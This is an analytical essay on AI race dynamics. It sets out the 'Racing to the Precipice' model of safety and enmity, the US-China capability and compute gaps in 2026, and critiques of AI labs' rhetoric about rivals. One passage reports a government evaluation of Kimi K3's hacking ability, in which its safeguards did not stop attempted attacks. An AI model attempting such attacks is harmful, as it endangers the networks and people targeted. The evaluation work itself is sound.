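*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formally models this relationship. Jeffrey Ding later cited the model against Anthropic's paper on 2028. Each team has a capability level c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

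A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader's safety will then be

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

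The reason lies in the follower's choice. To win, the follower has to make up for its lower capability by taking fewer precautions, so its safety must be just below s − Δ. Winning is therefore worth almost s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower will undercut the leader only if

s − Δ > s(1 − e),

which is the same as s > Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it raises its safety to Δ/e and stops there.

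With a lead of 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Follower's payoff if the leader wins | Follower's payoff if it undercuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns match because the leader chooses the highest safety that doesn't give the follower a reason to undercut it. If the leader in the second row chose a safety of 0.9, the follower could win with a safety of almost 0.7. The follower would get only 0.54 from letting the leader win, so it would undercut, and the leader would have to cut its precautions in response. To be completely safe when the follower has an enmity of 1, the leader needs a lead of 1, five times what it needs in the first row.

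The more capable team wins in every row, so the race never changes who builds AI. It only makes the winner's AI more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the follower's matters in this derivation. Whatever the leader's enmity, it always does better by winning with its higher level of safety than by letting the follower win with a lower one. If the United States leads, American safety in the model therefore depends on how much Chinese developers dread an American victory. The DeepSeek researcher who compared Anthropic's control of AGI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first expressed an enmity close to 1.

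This complicates the case for chip controls. Suppose the controls double the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4, but also convince Chinese developers that the United States wants to dominate them, which doubles their enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader's safety stays at 0.5. The controls make the leader safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase the enmity.

The stop-and-assist clause in OpenAI's Charter has the opposite effect. A lab that is content for a trustworthy competitor to win has an enmity of 0 towards it and gains nothing by skimping on safety to beat it, so the competitor can take every precaution even if its lead is tiny.

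The paper also calculates the overall risk of disaster when teams' capabilities are random. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and all the teams know them, its formulas give a 67% risk with two teams and an enmity of 1, and a 42% risk if the enmity is halved. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the risk is 83%, because the best two of five teams are usually closer in capability than two teams would be if there were no others. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge. OpenAI's founders did the opposite by setting up another lab to balance Google.

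More surprisingly, if neither of two teams with an enmity of 1 knows anyone's capability, including its own, the risk falls from 67% to 50%. A team that knows it is just behind has a strong reason to cut corners. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside every lab, mainly to let labs trust one another enough to agree on limits. The result seems to count against these evaluators, since they might reveal how close the race is, but the basic model doesn't include such agreements. The paper also warns that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

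The percentages are not forecasts for real labs. Nobody knows how to convert an eight-month lead into a value of Δ, and the model leaves out much of what OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about:

- It assumes that the first AI settles everything, so a follower can't recover or deter the winner.
- Capabilities are fixed. A follower can't copy the leader's work, and a government can't slow a rival by withholding chips.
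- A follower can only cut its precautions. It can't attack the leader's data centres, as critics of the 2024 essays feared.
- Precautions always cost speed, although some safety methods also make a better product.
- Teams know exactly how safe each project is and how likely it is to end in disaster.

In a footnote, the paper suggests extending its model to include uncertainty, enmities that differ between teams, and a race that unfolds over time. The relationship between enmity and caution would probably still hold, since it only requires that teams that dread losing take more risks to avoid it.

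### Why the fear of Google faded

The labs may have named a new rival because the facts about the rivals had changed, or because they were addressing different people. Or they may have already decided to build AGI and could have used any rival to justify it.

The founders who feared Google and the founders who feared careless developers were different people, so that shift was not a change of mind. The later emphasis on China does need explaining, because Altman and Amodei were still running OpenAI and Anthropic.

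Google really was strong in AI in 2015. Karen Hao, a journalist and a severe critic of OpenAI, told an interviewer that Google then had "a monopoly on a lot of top AI research talent", according to a transcript published by The Singju Post. Her view carries more weight than the founders' because she has no reason to flatter their account. Microsoft's chief executive and Sutskever described Google's position in similar terms, but Microsoft had since invested in OpenAI and Sutskever was arguing for a bigger budget. These are all judgements by interested or well-informed people, and no standard index of AI capability existed in 2015 to check them against.

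By 2021 Google was no longer so far ahead. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 and had Microsoft's money, and another well-funded lab was about to join them. A new group of founders therefore had more reason to worry about how all these companies would behave than about Google alone. These facts are a good explanation of why the feared rival changed from Google to careless labs.

### China before and after DeepSeek

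DeepSeek's R1 came too late to be the reason the labs began to present China as the rival to fear. Aschenbrenner, Altman and Amodei published their essays in June, July and October 2024, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, dates R1's release to 20 January 2025. R1 did give both labs a powerful example for their proposals to the White House.

China had made no earlier breakthrough of the same kind. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability, and American developers built every model at the frontier of that index from 2023 to the end of 2025. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the gap stayed between four and 14 months. Aschenbrenner's argument was about what China could do once it began to try.

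By 2024, the essayists had come to expect very powerful AI sooner. Aschenbrenner thought it plausible by 2027, and Amodei soon gave similar dates. A government that is months behind matters much more if AGI is two or three years away and a few months could decide a war than if AGI is decades away. So the labs' fear of China may have grown because their forecasts changed, even though China's position had not changed much. Forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than model release dates, and a company raising money to build AGI has an incentive to say it will arrive soon.

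### How far behind China was in 2026

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models in 2026 ranged from almost nothing to most of a year, largely because the tests measured different things. In April CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Futurism quoted, the best American model led by only 2.7% in March. CAISI used a set of benchmarks, while Stanford used scores from Arena, a site that ranks models by which answers people prefer. People can prefer a model's answers even if it fails at harder work.

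The same thing happened with Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released on 16 July. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding, which means building what users see on a website. Axios responded with the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a much larger gap in hacking. In one test, models had to write a working attack for each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The most capable American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The United States still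 had a lead in computer security, the field that had given Anthropic its best example of why a lead matters.

The joint assessment also gives some support to the fear of careless Chinese labs, since K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. But the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results don't show which country's safeguards work better.

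By December the gap looked wider. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why have American large models pulled ahead again?"), the Chinese AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) reported scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, while China's best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked twelfth. The same Kimi model had ranked fourth on an older version of the index, which the tester made harder in late October by adding more real software engineering and scientific research. 祁 thought the new tests were fairer because they measured whether a model could finish difficult work on its own. If so, some of the gap had existed before October, but the older tests had not measured it.

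In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November, Dan Wang, who writes about China's economy and politics, put the American lead at six to nine months. Later that month, Parekh wrote in a newsletter that a lead of three to six months was growing to nine. He reported that Washington and the American labs had just moved to block smuggled chips, foreign rentals and distillation simultaneously. These measures could provide the test that Anthropic's argument needed, because Anthropic had credited much of China's progress to those three routes. But they can't explain much of a gap that had already opened by November. Another possible cause is that American labs now use their best models to build better ones, which 祁 suspects is becoming the most important cause.

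The gap in compute is larger and easier to see. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much as China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied satellite photographs of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling equipment on its roofs to estimate how much power the buildings could use and how many chips they held. They put the total at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. Only two other Chinese sites that they examined were likely to match or slightly exceed it. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had about 14 times as much capacity, and they expect the Huawei site to remain far behind it until at least 2028.

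Chinese factories are not closing the gap quickly. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip. They found that Huawei would produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, which is close to the 4% figure Anthropic used in May. Wang's ratio is better for China because Chinese labs also use Nvidia chips that they buy, smuggle or rent. Chinese companies are also short of money. Brookings reported that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on it in 2025 alone.

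So the labs are right that Chinese models are close behind and that compute is China's main weakness. The figures give less support to the idea that China would be first if one American lab held back. In the December ranking, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each scored 62, three points behind Anthropic's best model, while China's best was 18 points behind. If Anthropic had stopped, OpenAI or Google would have taken the lead. Google, which OpenAI was founded to beat, was still much closer to the lead on this measure than any Chinese lab.

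*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that makes this point more strongly. According to the passage, the story of a race between the United States and China began as "a fiction", and the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies. "Fiction" goes too far for 2026, when Chinese labs were only months behind and some wanted models that could train themselves. But the passage is right that the most immediate pressure on an American lab came mostly from other American companies.

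### Whether China's leaders are pursuing AGI

A country can build strong AI without trying to build AGI first. Wang writes that Beijing has concentrated on using AI to improve manufacturing and has avoided Silicon Valley's talk of mass unemployment and extinction. He adds that some Chinese researchers expect to reach general intelligence by combining AI with robots rather than mainly by building better models. According to the American bank JPMorganChase, the United States is betting that the most capable models will bring a lasting strategic advantage, while China is betting that widespread use of AI and its integration into physical systems will matter more.

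Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's different priorities to the limits its industry faces as well as to government policy. This makes China's intentions harder to judge, because a government that lacks the chips for an all-out attempt at AGI will naturally emphasise robots and factories, and might change its plans if it got the chips. Supporters of export controls can therefore argue that Beijing seems uninterested in AGI partly because the controls work.

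China's companies also differ from its government. Zhipu and Tencent have shown interest in AI that improves itself. In November, the Party's theory journal treated an intelligence explosion as a danger and did not call for a national effort to achieve one first. The evidence suggests that some Chinese labs are pursuing AGI and that the state supports their industry for other reasons, but it does not point to a Chinese Manhattan Project.

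Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to race if the idea of an AI race takes hold. American talk of a race could help spread that idea. The American labs could then cite the Chinese effort as proof that they had been right, and it would be hard to tell whether they had predicted the danger or helped to cause it.

### What Washington wanted to hear

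In 2023, Altman told senators about the harm the AI industry might do, and in 2025 he told them that a heavy approval process would be disastrous. Hao attributes the change to his audience. She told Democracy Now! (2025) that Altman first drew the senators away from jobs, copyright and the environment by warning of AI systems that might escape from their data centres. This shifted their attention from present regulation to future regulation. Under Trump, she said, he "changed tactics" and told them that anything more than light regulation would stop America from beating China.

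This fits the two hearings well, except that Altman's 2023 proposal could have hurt OpenAI. A licensing agency with the power to revoke licences could have stopped the company's most important products, which makes it less likely that he only wanted to distract the senators.

Trump's return to office can't explain how the emphasis on China began, since the 2024 essays all appeared before the November election. Washington was already worried about China, and senators were ready for an argument about it before Altman made China central to his case. *The three main doctrines* also reproduces an account of background conversations with President Biden's senior officials, which says that every conversation came back to China, whatever the officials said in public. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of the Senate's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, identifies "AI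 nationalism" as a recurring theme, defined as the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests.

By 2024, competition with China also supported what OpenAI wanted from Washington better than the dangers of AI did. Other companies made the same argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines what large AI companies told the White House about its AI Action Plan and finds that the industry had thoroughly adopted the language of national security. Google, which OpenAI's founders had wanted to stop from building AGI first, was now making the same kind of appeal as OpenAI to the same officials, writing that "policy decisions will determine" the outcome of a "global AI competition".

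When companies with different histories and fears make the same argument to the same officials, the officials' preferences are probably part of the reason. But the companies could also all have noticed the same facts about China, so a better test is whether someone says the same thing to officials and in private. Altman fails this test in 2017, when he warned intelligence officers about China while his colleagues considered raising money from it. Amodei does better, because he expressed the same dislike of giving authoritarian governments control over AI in public and in a 2025 message to staff about Gulf investment that was not meant for publication. He also refused the Pentagon's terms, which put him in conflict with the government he had been trying to persuade.

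The audience therefore explains Altman's emphasis better than Amodei's. Even for Altman, it explains which danger he stressed but doesn't show whether he believed in it.

### What studies of the rhetoric can measure

Several researchers have analysed AI executives' writing more systematically. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) examines a set of texts by leading AI executives. It identifies each text's main point and intended readers, then codes passages as supporting or opposing what it calls the techno-supremacy doctrine. It counts the codes and calculates one score for how closely a text follows the doctrine and another for the balance between support and opposition. The study also records how the writers respond to concerns about AI, and uses the scores to choose passages for closer reading.

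*The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) uses close reading instead of counting to find features that two essays about AGI share despite their different lengths and styles. It argues that such features probably come from the writers' positions as heads of AI companies, not from their personalities. That could help explain why Altman and Amodei, who dislike each other and disagree about a good deal, both arrived at an argument about democracies and authoritarian states within three months. But two executives in similar positions may also read the same news and use the same technology, and comparing their essays can't separate these causes.

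*The Compulsory Imaginary* says it studies how the essays work as texts and has no evidence about whether they persuade anyone. Its method also can't show whether the essays' writers were sincere.

These studies also don't track each lab's choice of rival from year to year. Doing so would require dated documents from each lab, including private messages and statements to different audiences. Researchers could then record which developer the lab feared, what harm that developer might do and what the lab was asking for. If labs choose the rival to suit their audience, they should name different rivals to different readers in the same month. If they are responding to facts, their public and private documents should change together after events such as the release of R1. Musk's lawsuit revealed many of OpenAI's early emails, but nothing comparable exists for Anthropic, so researchers counting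 what is available now could wrongly conclude that the labs held different beliefs.

### Hao's "evil empire"

Hao's main argument is that the rival matters less than what a company gets by naming one. Her book *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on about 300 interviews, according to Hendrix, who interviewed her for Tech Policy Press. It compares AI companies to colonial empires. One feature she thinks they share is a story about fierce competition (The Diplomat, 2025). Past empires described themselves as the good empire that had to beat an evil one. Hao thinks AI companies often deliberately present China as the "evil empire" to justify gathering ever more labour, talent and intellectual property.

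Hao applies the same suspicion to OpenAI's founding. She told Big Think that she once believed the company had begun with good intentions and later gone wrong, but that she now thinks Musk and Altman were unhappy that Google dominated AI and wanted to dominate it themselves. In the interview published by The Singju Post, she explains the nonprofit as a way to attract researchers with a mission, since Altman was starting late and could not match Google's money.

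The founders' emails are compatible with this account but don't settle whether it is right. Sutskever's wish for an overwhelming hardware advantage fits it, but the letter he and Brockman sent Musk about control of AGI fits it less well. If they had wanted only to replace Google, they would have had less reason to risk losing their richest supporter over who would control AGI.

If labs use rivals as replaceable justifications, you would expect them to keep building after a rival stops being a threat, and OpenAI did. It was founded to prevent one company from dominating AI, and by 2023 Google no longer dominated. OpenAI could have concluded that it had succeeded and turned to safety research or to helping a more careful lab. Instead it expanded, and by the next year its chief executive was publicly warning about Russia and China. The Charter's commitment to stay at the cutting edge gave OpenAI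 a reason to continue no matter who the rival was, which is close to Hao's point.

Labs can also be expected to abandon promises they made because of one rival when those promises threaten their ability to compete. This is why OpenAI loosened its nonprofit structure and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if other labs did not.

Hao's account explains less well the decisions that hurt the labs' business. If Anthropic had treated China only as an excuse, it would not have needed to give up sales to Chinese-owned customers, and if it had cared only about growth, it would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms. The policies also differed by rival, which would be surprising if the rivals were interchangeable. Nobody proposed chip controls against Google or promised to stop competing with the Chinese Communist Party and assist it.

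The change in 2026 is also hard to explain as a search for a rival that would justify moving faster. When Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models in July, Amodei could easily have used this to argue for more speed. In September he instead called for American labs to slow down, and then had to explain why China's progress did not rule this out.

A weaker version of Hao's argument fits the history better. Most of the dangers the labs described were real. Google was powerful, careless development had already caused incidents, and the Chinese government uses AI for surveillance. But the labs tended to emphasise dangers that someone could reduce by building AGI first. The same facts could have led them to campaign for public control of AI or a treaty against building AGI, but neither lab made such a campaign its main strategy.

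The losses and delays they accepted fit this version too. Anthropic could lose Chinese customers and Pentagon contracts and still train the best models. The delays that affected development were short, or came after an accident, as when OpenAI paused training in September. A longer delay would be a better test. If the American lead has really grown to nine months, the labs can slow down under Amodei's own rule, but if Hao is right, they will find a reason to keep going.
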